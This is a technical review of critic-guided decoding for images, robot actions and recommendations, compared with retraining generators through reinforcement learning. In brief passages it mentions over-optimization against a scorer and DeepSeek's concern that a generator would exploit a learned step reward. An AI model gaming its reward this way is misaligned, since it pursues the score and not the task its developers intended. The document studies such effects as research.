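Guidance works only if the critic can predict something about the finished sequence from a prefix. It may fail to because the result is still open, in which case all candidates have about the same value and even an exact critic can't help. The prefix may also determine much of the result already, but in a form the critic can't interpret. In images, robot actions and recommendations, both problems depend on how the designer divided the output into tokens and on the order in which the generator produces them.

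### Pictures in row order and in order of importance

A typical autoregressive image generator fills in the picture row by row from the top left corner, with each token describing one small patch. After a tenth of the tokens, the picture may show only a strip of wall, regardless of the prompt.

Gao, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared this arrangement with FlexTok, whose tokens don't belong to particular places, in *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search*. During FlexTok's training, the token sequence is cut off at a random length, and the decoder has to reconstruct the whole image from what remains. The first token therefore carries the most useful information about the whole picture, and later tokens add detail. When the researchers decoded a single first token nine times with different random seeds, the pictures all showed the same kind of thing, such as plants, bags or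 furniture.

The main experiment used two generators with the same architecture, training data and training computation, one for each token order. The scorer was CLIPScore, an existing model that measures how well a finished image matches a text. It was not trained on prefixes. Beam search kept five prefixes and tried ten extensions of each at 32 points in the sequence. On 300 captions, it raised the average CLIPScore from 80.4 to 93.4 with ordered tokens but only from 79.1 to 81.6 with row order. Best-of-N improved both generators about equally, so the difference came from scoring prefixes.

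The search used 1,280 token evaluations and 1,600 verifier calls per image, a total similar to best-of-11's. But this count excludes converting each prefix into an image, which took most of the running time at larger search budgets.

Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with two other generators, which draw objects from a named category. The table shows average CLIPScores. Lookahead search is beam search that completes each candidate to score it, then discards the completion.

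| Generator | Token order | No search | Best-of-10 | Beam search | Lookahead search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semanticist | By importance | 74.6 | 81.8 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
| LlamaGen | Row by row | 76.9 | 82.5 | 80.4 | 82.0 |

With row order, beam search did worse than best-of-10. Completing the candidates before scoring them recovered most of the loss but took much more computation. With ordered tokens, completing them added only half a point, so the prefixes were nearly as informative to the verifier as finished images.

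Gao and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Let $B$ be the largest possible difference between a prefix's score and the score of its best completion. If the search drops the best prefix for another, it may have underrated the best one by up to $B$ and overrated the other by up to $B$. The final score is then at most $2B$ below the best possible, plus any later losses. Ordered tokens should reduce $B$ because a decoded prefix resembles the finished image. However, FlexTok's training reduces the average difference, while the bound depends on the largest. Since one first token can lead to many different pictures, the bound is probably loose where early pruning matters most.

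In another experiment, the researchers replaced the generator with candidate tokens drawn uniformly at random and used beam search to choose among them. The resulting images showed the right object for 79% of one-object prompts and both objects for 32% of two-object prompts. The text-conditioned generator reached 97% and 48% without search, and 100% and 81% with it.

### Pictures that start blurred

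Infinity, a 2-billion-parameter image generator, produces an image from coarse to fine in 13 steps, called scales, each of which adds all the tokens for one resolution. An early prefix is a very blurred version of the whole picture. Gao and colleagues considered the first four scales too coarse to score, so they searched only over the other nine. Beam search raised Infinity's CLIPScore by 6.2 points, compared with 5.3 for the row-order generator Janus and 9.6 for FlexTok with the same number of search steps.

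In *TTS-VAR*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025) found that ImageReward, an off-the-shelf model of human preferences, predicted the quality of the final image poorly from early scales but well from late ones. The overall layout was already recognisable at early scales, so their method groups early candidates by visual similarity and keeps one from each group. It uses ImageReward to resample candidates only at late scales. With eight finished images per prompt, the method scored 0.75 on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, numbers, colours and positions, compared with 0.74 for best-of-8 and 0.69 for a single sample. Chen and colleagues report that their method matched best-of-8 with only two finished images, although it started with 16 candidates. The extra candidates add little computation because early scales contain few tokens.

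The beam search in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) scores finished images instead of blurred ones. At each of the 13 scales, it extends each of three prefixes in five ways, completes all 15 candidates, and scores them with an off-the-shelf verifier, producing 195 images in total. A candidate at the first scale needs 13 passes of the generator and one at the last scale needs a single pass, so the search takes 1,365 passes, compared with 2,535 for 195 independent images. The saving in computation is proportionally smaller than the saving in passes, because the search reuses the early scales, which need little computation, but still runs the computation-heavy final scale 195 times.

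On 200 prompts, the average ImageReward score was 0.94 for a single sample, 1.48 for the best of 195 and 1.59 for beam search. ImageReward also guided the search, so the gains partly come from selecting images by the same score that measured them. T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark, provides better evidence. Its score for placing objects correctly rose from 0.26 to 0.27 with best-of-195 and to 0.30 with beam search. When LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, was the verifier, best-of-195 scored 0.35 and beam search scored 0.36. For this skill, a better verifier mattered more than a better search. But LLaVA-OneVision takes about 98 seconds to score 195 images, while ImageReward takes about 5 seconds.

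Riise and colleagues also tried giving more candidates to the early scales, where scores varied most. This took 40% more passes than spreading the same number of candidates evenly and barely changed the results. A likely reason is that each candidate gets only one completion. At an early scale, nearly everything about the picture is still random, so much of the variation in scores comes from later choices.

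### Rejecting only what has already failed

A strip from the top of a picture can't show that the picture will be good, but it can sometimes show that the picture will be wrong. If the prompt asks for four bags and the top half already contains five handles, the generator can't remove one. Park, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Progress by Pieces*, use this asymmetry with row-order generators:

1. Generate four versions of the top quarter of the image.
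2. Ask GPT-4.1 whether each could still satisfy the prompt, and replace the impossible ones with copies of the others.
3. Extend the four prefixes to half the image and repeat the check.
4. Complete all four, and let another vision-language model choose the best.

GPT-4.1 is again an off-the-shelf verifier with no training on prefixes. Park and colleagues avoid ranking the candidates, since a strip could score badly only because an object belongs further down the image.

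GPT-4.1 also rewrites the prompt to fit what the generator has already drawn. If the prompt is for eight bears and the top half has three, the new prompt specifies three at the top and five at the bottom. With both techniques, four images from the generator Janus-Pro averaged 0.564 on T2I-CompBench++, compared with 0.493 for best-of-8. They took 36.5 seconds, while best-of-8 took 49.1.

Most of this gain came from the rewriting. Without it, the average was 0.475, below best-of-8 but above the 0.420 for a single image. With LlamaGen, a weaker generator, even the full method with four images scored 0.415, slightly below the 0.423 for best-of-8.

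A scorer can also be trained to detect when a prefix is ready to judge. In *Can We Generate Images with CoT?*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Show-o, which fills in tokens all over the image over several steps. They found that an ordinary process reward model helped little because early images were too blurred and late ones too similar. Their own reward model, PARM, first assesses whether an intermediate image is clear enough to evaluate, then whether it could become a good one, and finally chooses among the finished images. With 20 candidates, PARM raised Show-o's GenEval score from 0.53 to 0.67. PARM is the only image scorer described here that was trained for unfinished images.

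### Robot actions in a simulator

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "move ketchup to basket", and produces a short series of movements called an action chunk. *V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) adds a critic to one such model, Octo, whose weights stay frozen. The critic is a 2.4-million-parameter network that reads Octo's internal vector for the current situation.

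The labels came from unguided attempts at each task in LIBERO, a simulator of a robot arm. If an attempt succeeded after $T$ decisions, the situation at decision $t$ got the label $0.99^{T-t}$, and every situation in a failed attempt got 0. This is label copying with a discount. A situation 100 decisions before success gets 0.37, so the critic learns to give higher scores when success is closer, as well as when it is more likely.

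Most labels were close to zero, and the researchers discarded many of these to keep the critic from learning to predict zero everywhere. For one group of tasks, this increased the share of higher labels from about 7% to 50%. Ignoring the discount, the critic would then predict a value of about 0.59 for a situation with a 10% chance of success. The order of the predictions may stay the same, but their size also matters because the search adds them to an exploration bonus.

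The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search in which each branch is an action chunk. The simulator calculates the result of each chunk, and the critic scores the new situation. The table shows the percentage of 100 attempts that succeeded in each group of tasks, with up to 10 or 30 minutes of search per attempt.

| Tasks | Octo alone | Search, 10 min | Search with critic, 10 min | Search, 30 min | Search with critic, 30 min |
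|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 37 | 82 | 85 | 87 | 93 |
| Spatial relations | 81 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 97 |
| Goals | 88 | 92 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| Long tasks | 38 | 77 | 75 | 81 | 85 |
| Varied tasks | 57 | 90 | 89 | 88 | 90 |
| Average | 60.2 | 87.4 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 91.6 |

Search alone accounts for most of the improvement. On average, the critic added nothing with 10 minutes and 3.2 points with 30 minutes, and the standard error of that 3.2-point difference is about 1.9 points.

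Ren and colleagues examined the failures on the three hardest object tasks to explain the 10-minute result. In 13 of the 15 failures with the critic, the search ran out of time before the robot made its first move. The critic's values for the situations considered were all between −0.01 and 0.02, so they barely distinguished one branch from another. Longer searches reached situations closer to completion, where values should differ more.

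The simulator shows where the gripper and objects would end up after each chunk of actions, and it detects when the task is complete, so the search can find a working plan even without a critic. Text generation usually lacks this feedback, except when software can run the code or check the proof. But these results come from ideal conditions, because planning and testing used the same simulator. A real robot would need a model of its surroundings, and errors in that model could lead the search to a bad plan.

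### Recommendations as short codes

Some recommendation systems represent each item as a short sequence of codes and predict a user's next item one code at a time. The first code limits the choice to the items that share it, so the value of a one-code prefix is the average response to that group of items. Beam search that ranks prefixes by likelihood can drop a whole group before the system considers the valuable items in it.

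*Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* adds a small scoring head that takes a generator's internal vectors as input. Both train on the same batches, but the head's errors do not update the generator. The labels record whether the user clicked on an item, watched for a long time, followed the streamer or sent a gift. Each label is copied to all the item's codes. The labels reflect real responses to items the platform showed, which may differ from those the generator would produce.

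If the head predicts a probability $\hat r$ of a click, beam search ranks each candidate code by

$$\log P+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\hat r}{1-\hat r}$$

where $P$ is the generator's probability for the code. At $\beta=1$ and with rare clicks, this is almost the same as FUDGE's rule of multiplying the two probabilities.

The decoder can score all candidates, or first discard most of them by likelihood and score the rest. Scoring all of them gave the best results but took the most time. Scoring all candidates only for the first code was nearly as good and took about as little time as discarding first for every code, which suggests that the first choice matters most.

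On Amazon reviews of sports products, the new method's top ten recommendations included the user's actual next item 4.95% of the time. TIGER, which decodes by likelihood alone, reached 4.00%. *PROMISE* (2026), an earlier method that widens the beam and uses a process reward model to choose which prefixes to keep, reached 4.44%. The new method's team reimplemented *PROMISE* to get that figure because the original code was unavailable.

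In a two-week test on the live-streaming service of the video platform Kuaishou, guidance towards clicks raised the click-through rate by 0.392% and watch time by 0.689%. The gains are small, but they are based on what real users did, whereas most of the image results depend on scores from other models.

### What carries over from text

Copied labels, beam search and the weighted sum of log-probability and score work outside text with few changes. Over-optimization also occurs in these settings. When Gao and colleagues increased the number of search steps with FlexTok from 64 to 256, CLIPScore rose from 98 to 111, but ImageReward fell from 0.60 to 0.43.

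The choice of scorer also matters. Gao and colleagues compared eight scorers in the same nine-step search, including preference models, an aesthetic score, a rule-based object checker and the generator's own likelihood. GenEval accuracy was 57% without search, and ranged from 59% with the aesthetic score to 67% with ImageReward. Combining all eight scorers also gave 67%. Using the benchmark's own grading as the scorer gave 76%.

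The token order affects when to start scoring and which decisions a score can support. When an image is generated row by row, the score of a partial image may justify rejecting it if it has already gone wrong. If the tokens are ordered so that the most informative come first, scores can justify choosing the best of several candidates from the first token. Text generators write from left to right, but they can still put the most informative part first, for example by stating a plan before the details. Gao and colleagues suggest that ordered tokens might also help with text and video, but they tested only images.

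## Guidance compared with retraining the generator

Guided decoding and retraining can target the same tilted distribution. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty adjusts the generator's weights until its ordinary samples come close to that distribution, whereas guidance leaves the weights unchanged and requires extra computation for every output. The better choice depends on how many outputs the system will produce and how close each method gets to the target distribution in practice.

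### When retraining becomes cheaper

Suppose the generator has 7 billion parameters, the critic has 1 billion, and each response is 1,000 tokens long. Running one token through a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six.

Retraining the generator on 1 million of its own responses takes $1.4\times10^{19}$ operations to generate them and $4.2\times10^{19}$ to train on them, for a total of $5.6\times10^{19}$. Training the critic on the same number of responses takes $2.0\times10^{19}$, mostly to generate them. Retraining therefore needs $3.6\times10^{19}$ more operations at the start.

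Now suppose the guided decoder chooses among $K=8$ candidates for every block. The generator writes eight times as much text and the critic reads all of it, which takes $1.28\times10^{14}$ operations per response. The retrained generator needs $1.4\times10^{13}$, so guidance adds $1.14\times10^{14}$. The break-even number of responses is

$$n=\frac{3.6\times10^{19}}{1.14\times10^{14}}\approx316{,}000$$

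A service that answers a million requests a day would reach this number in under eight hours, while a researcher who needs 10,000 solutions would never reach it. The table also gives the break-even point for two forms of token-level guidance.

| Form of guidance | Extra operations per response | Break-even number of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level, critic scores the whole vocabulary in one pass | $2\times10^{12}$ | 18 million |
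| Token-level, critic scores 10 candidates separately | $2\times10^{13}$ | 1.8 million |
| Blockwise, 8 candidates | $1.14\times10^{14}$ | 316,000 |

These figures depend heavily on the size of the training run. If retraining needed 10 million responses and the critic still needed 1 million, the break-even point for blockwise guidance would rise to 4.7 million. Guidance also has an advantage when objectives change. When Mudgal and colleagues guided a chatbot towards helpful and harmless replies, the replies became longer. Adding a second critic that penalised length kept the length unchanged without retraining the generator, but reduced quality somewhat.

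The calculation also assumes that retraining doesn't change the length of the outputs. *KARL* (2026), a report from the software company Databricks on an agent that answers questions by searching document collections, found that reinforcement learning made the agent cheaper to run per question than the model it started from, because the agent learned to search more efficiently. Training a model to reason at length can have the opposite effect. On a set of competition problems, the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) wrote about ten times as many tokens as GPT-4o, which had no such training.

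The compute needed for training varies widely. Training DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU hour, not counting the training of its base model. Rashid and colleagues, by contrast, adapted an existing reward model to score prefixes in about two hours on four GPUs.

Published estimates of how much computation guidance adds can be too low. Rashid and colleagues calculate that scoring ten candidates per token adds 4.3 times the generator's computation for GPT-2 Large and 0.47 times for Llama 2 7B, compared with 9 times for best-of-10. But they count only one new token per critic call. Their critic, DeBERTa, is bidirectional, so it has to reprocess the whole prefix for every candidate, and the true overhead grows with the length of the text.

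### Delay and memory

How long a user waits depends on how much of the computation can run in parallel, as well as on the total amount. Eight candidate blocks can be generated in parallel, so on hardware with spare capacity a response takes only a little longer than usual. On busy hardware, the extra candidates take capacity from other requests. Token-level guidance needs less arithmetic, but the generator has to wait for the critic after every token.

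At two bytes per parameter, the generator in the example takes 14 GB of memory and the critic adds 2 GB. Each prefix needs more memory for its stored activations, about 0.5 GB per 1,000 tokens in a model built like Llama 2 7B. Best-of-8 would need about 4 GB for its eight responses. Blockwise candidates share all the text before the current block, so if the software stores the shared part only once, they need little more memory than a single response.

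Training takes far more memory than inference because the hardware also has to hold gradients and the optimizer's running averages. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for the generator and 16 GB for the critic. For a team with one GPU, this can rule out full retraining regardless of how many outputs it plans to produce.

### Reward and KL divergence

Mudgal and colleagues compared guidance with three ways of retraining the generator: PPO, direct preference optimization (DPO) and identity preference optimization (IPO). DPO trains the generator on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. IPO is a variant of DPO with a different penalty against extreme changes. For DPO and IPO, the researchers sampled pairs from the model during training and used the reward to pick the better response. The generator was the smallest PaLM 2 model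 in the study.

Each method was run at several strengths, and the rewards were compared at similar KL divergence. With response length as the reward, both token-level and blockwise guidance had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than the retrained generators. On helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise guidance did far better than PPO and IPO. It also beat IPO on summaries.

The comparison was biased towards retraining, because PPO, DPO and IPO directly optimise the trade-off it measured. It also used an upper bound on the KL divergence for blockwise guidance, which makes that method's trade-off look worse than it is.

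Even so, the results don't show that the maximum achievable reward is higher with guidance than with retraining. No method can get more reward than the tilted distribution at the same KL divergence, so the retrained generators must have fallen short of what their objective allows. Better tuning or longer training might have closed the gap. KL divergence also doesn't measure the compute needed to produce several candidates for every response.

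To match the number of samples, Mudgal and colleagues drew as many from the DPO-trained generator as blockwise guidance used and kept the best response. With length as the reward, blockwise guidance of the original generator still did better at $K=4$, 8 and 16, by a margin that grew with $K$. They concluded that blockwise guidance is "strictly better than DPO", but length is an unusually easy reward to predict. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they tested only $K=4$ and applied both blockwise guidance and best-of-4 to the DPO-trained generator. The two methods performed equally well, so the critic's prefix scores gave no advantage.

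Rashid and colleagues' comparisons are also mixed. On summaries, their guided decoder, PARGS, had an average reward of 2.36, compared with 0.81 for DPO and 2.41 for PPO, and the difference from PPO is well within the margin of error. On dialogue, DPO scored −0.79 and PARGS −0.88, and GPT-4 preferred DPO's response in 59% of comparisons. On general instructions, PARGS scored 0.21 and DPO scored −0.57, but the generator DPO started from scored −0.18. The DPO training run probably went badly, so this result is weak evidence against retraining.

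### Using one critic with several generators

Reusing a critic can avoid most of the initial work that guidance requires. Mudgal and colleagues trained critics for their smallest PaLM 2 generator and applied them, without further training, to two larger PaLM 2 models. The reward was length for one model and helpfulness and harmlessness for the other. In both cases, guidance performed about as well as best-of-N, the strongest baseline. If they had retrained the small generator instead, they could not have used its new weights in the larger models.

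Rashid and colleagues argue that Controlled Decoding's critic has to be retrained for each new generator because it is trained on that generator's rollouts. They are right in theory, but retraining may be unnecessary in practice, since blockwise guidance only needs the critic to rank a few continuations correctly, and a longer or more polite reply may rank highly whichever model completes it.

Both swaps stayed within one family of 2023 models, so the experiments don't test generators that differ more. Neither swap involved problems with right and wrong answers, where one generator may recover from an error that another can't. Wang and colleagues' more recent results on competition mathematics suggest that reusing a critic has limits on such problems. Their critic, trained on a small model's completions, beat majority voting by much less with a 14-billion-parameter generator than with a 7-billion-parameter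 one, although the larger generator also had a smaller search budget.

Their results also illustrate how much computation a small guided model can need to match a large one. The guided 14-billion-parameter model averaged 61.0%, about the same as a single answer from DeepSeek-R1 at 60.8%. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. The smaller model generated 64 responses per problem, which would take about 24 times as much computation as DeepSeek-R1's single answer if all responses were equally long. A majority vote without the critic reached 59.6%, so repeated sampling explains most of the match.

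### Retraining first, then guiding

The two methods can also be combined. Mudgal and colleagues applied their critic to a DPO-trained generator without having trained the critic on that generator's outputs. With $K=8$, this combination did about as well as guiding the original generator with $K=32$, at a similar estimated KL divergence of about 5. DPO had already made good responses more common, so the search needed fewer candidates to find one.

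In the compute example, reducing $K$ from 32 to 8 saves $3.84\times10^{14}$ operations per response. These savings would offset the computation used for retraining after about 146,000 responses, even though guidance continues.

*KARL* combines the methods on a harder task. Its specialist agent answers questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark in which each answer must satisfy several conditions and the evidence is spread across about 100,000 documents. An agent may issue dozens of search queries before it answers, so a critic can steer it at many points.

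Databricks began with an open model, GLM 4.5 Air, and had it write training questions from the documents and attempt each one eight times. They discarded questions that it always or never got right. If $P$ is the current model and $y_1,\dots,y_G$ are its attempts at a question, training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{P(y_i)}-r(y_i)+\hat V\Big)^2,\qquad \hat V=\beta\log\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r(y_i)/\beta}$$

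Here $\hat V$ is an estimate of the question's soft value. For the tilted distribution, the scaled log-ratio equals the reward minus the true soft value, so the loss is zero if the estimate is exact. Retraining therefore has the same target distribution as soft-value guidance. The procedure can then be repeated with the new model in place of $P$, which moves the target further from the original generator.

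After this training, the team added a 4-billion-parameter critic. It learned from the retrained agent's own attempts, with the final right-or-wrong label copied to every token that the agent wrote but not to the text returned by the search tool. Guidance then works as follows:

1. The agent proposes two versions of its next step, such as a search query, a summary of its notes or a final answer.
2. The critic scores both, and the agent continues from the better one.
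3. Several such searches run independently.
4. A vote weighted by the critic's scores determines the final answer.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on 230 questions from 44.7% to 59.6%, and guidance with 17 parallel searches raised it to 70.4%. The second gain includes the benefit of making 17 attempts. Weighting the vote by the critic's scores did better than an unweighted vote, so the scores were informative. But a version of the agent trained on two tasks reached 69.5% by making 20 unguided attempts and then reading its own answers to produce a final one. The difference is two questions, too few to show that guiding each step was better than making more attempts.

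### DeepSeek's experience with critics and tree search

DeepSeek-R1's developers tried both process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search before its release in January 2025, but adopted neither. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. They also expected the generator to exploit a learned step reward, and retraining the reward model to prevent this would have complicated training. For mathematics and code, they instead rewarded only correct final answers and the required format.

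The tree-search experiments used a critic to guide the search for answers, then trained both the generator and the critic on the results, with the aim of improving each round. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, so the experiments limited the number of branches, which could leave the search stuck among poor options. It was also difficult to train a critic accurate enough for repeated improvement.

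These are mainly objections to using critics during large-scale training. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that a process reward model can help to rank finished responses or guide a search, and that tree search can improve outputs with a trained critic. Taking a majority vote over multiple samples also raised the finished model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 79.8% to 86.7%.

More recent accounts draw a similar distinction. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's success without a process reward model to answers that software can check, and warns that final rewards alone may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes methods that guide a later search with a reward function learned during reinforcement learning, so they need no separate step labels. *KARL* departs further from the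 early pessimism by training a new critic after reinforcement learning, though its evidence for step-by-step guidance is limited.

### Guiding models without post-training

A base model that has learned only to continue text may respond to a question with more questions. Developers normally fix this by post-training it on instructions and feedback. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* tests how much guidance can achieve without any change to the weights. Its method, energy-based decoding, uses a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters that scores complete responses, so it needs no prefix critic:

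1. Sample four responses and start with the one that has the highest reward.
2. Cut the current response at a random block boundary and let the generator rewrite everything after the cut.
3. Accept the new version if its reward is higher. Otherwise, accept it with probability $e^{-3.5d}$, where $d$ is the drop in reward, measured in standard deviations of the first four rewards.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twelve times.

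If the set of possible cuts were fixed, this walk would eventually sample from the tilted distribution. The generator's probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule because the generator also writes the proposals. But in the paper's implementation, the cuts depend on the length of the current response, so the cancellation isn't exact when a rewrite changes the length. Twelve rounds may also be too few to get close to that distribution.

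The table shows results for five base models without and with guidance. Results on MATH500 and HumanEval (a programming test) are the percentage of problems solved, and AlpacaEval is a score for following instructions. The last column shows how much longer guidance took on the paper's mathematics, science and programming tests.

| Base model | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Increase in time |
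|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.6 → 4.2 | 29.9 → 50.6 | 1.5 → 3.9 | 13× |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 → 3.2 | 14.7 → 23.2 | 2.2 → 7.2 | 8× |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.8 → 72.0 | 41.5 → 62.2 | 8.6 → 21.0 | 10× |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.0 → 79.2 | 59.8 → 68.9 | 8.8 → 44.5 | 11× |
| Olmo 3 7B | 36.6 → 70.4 | 31.7 → 56.7 | 14.6 → 28.2 | 22× |

The paper reports that guidance closed much of the gap between these models and their post-trained versions, and sometimes all of it. The guided models also became more similar to the post-trained ones in terms of which questions they answered correctly. The average correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.39, which still leaves large differences.

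Some of the gain comes from formatting. The share of Llama 3's MATH500 responses with a properly marked final answer rose from 3.2% to 28.5%, but only 4.2% were correct. The size of Qwen2.5's gain on MATH500 is uncertain, because the paper reports accuracy rising from 55.8% to 72.0% in one test and from 62.8% to 64.8% in another. The paper doesn't compare its method with best-of-N using the same reward model. The method generates the equivalent of roughly ten full responses (four initial samples plus twelve rewrites of about half a response each), so best-of-10 would have been a natural baseline.

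### Can guidance do more than select?

A critic only selects among continuations that the generator produces, so it can't add facts or techniques that the generator lacks. This may explain why guidance added 34 points on MATH500 for Olmo 3 but less than 3 for Llama 3. Retraining can add outside knowledge. DeepSeek's researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone, and it solved 47.0% of the 2024 AIME problems. When they instead fine-tuned the same base model on 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1, it solved 72.6%.

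Selection can still find many outputs that the generator can in principle produce but that ordinary sampling would almost never find, such as the 20 heads in a row in the coin example. In practice, the limit is often the critic's accuracy rather than the generator's range.

Reinforcement learning may have much the same limit. The tilted distribution gives no probability to outputs the original generator could never produce, whether a decoder samples from that distribution or training builds it into the weights. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati says DeepSeek's training can make the right answer the model's most likely guess if that answer is already among the base model's 15 most likely guesses.

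*KARL* argues that reinforcement learning does more than this. On a biomedical report-writing task, the better of two attempts by the retrained agent scored higher than the best of 16 by the original model. Among the training questions for BrowseComp-Plus that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, the retrained agent solved 37.2% at least once in 16 attempts, even though the team had excluded these questions from training.

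This shows that retraining made good answers much easier to reach, but the original model may already have been capable of them. A model with a 2% chance of solving a question per attempt fails 16 times in a row 72% of the time. Another 16 attempts would then succeed at least once 28% of the time without retraining. Testing the original model with hundreds or thousands of attempts would better show what it could already do.

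Retraining the generator can give the critic better candidates to score. In one test of energy-based decoding, Llama 3.1 8B solved 1.7% of MATH500 problems on its own and 2.4% with guidance. After fine-tuning on 10,000 varied examples, it solved 4.6% without guidance and 15.0% with it.
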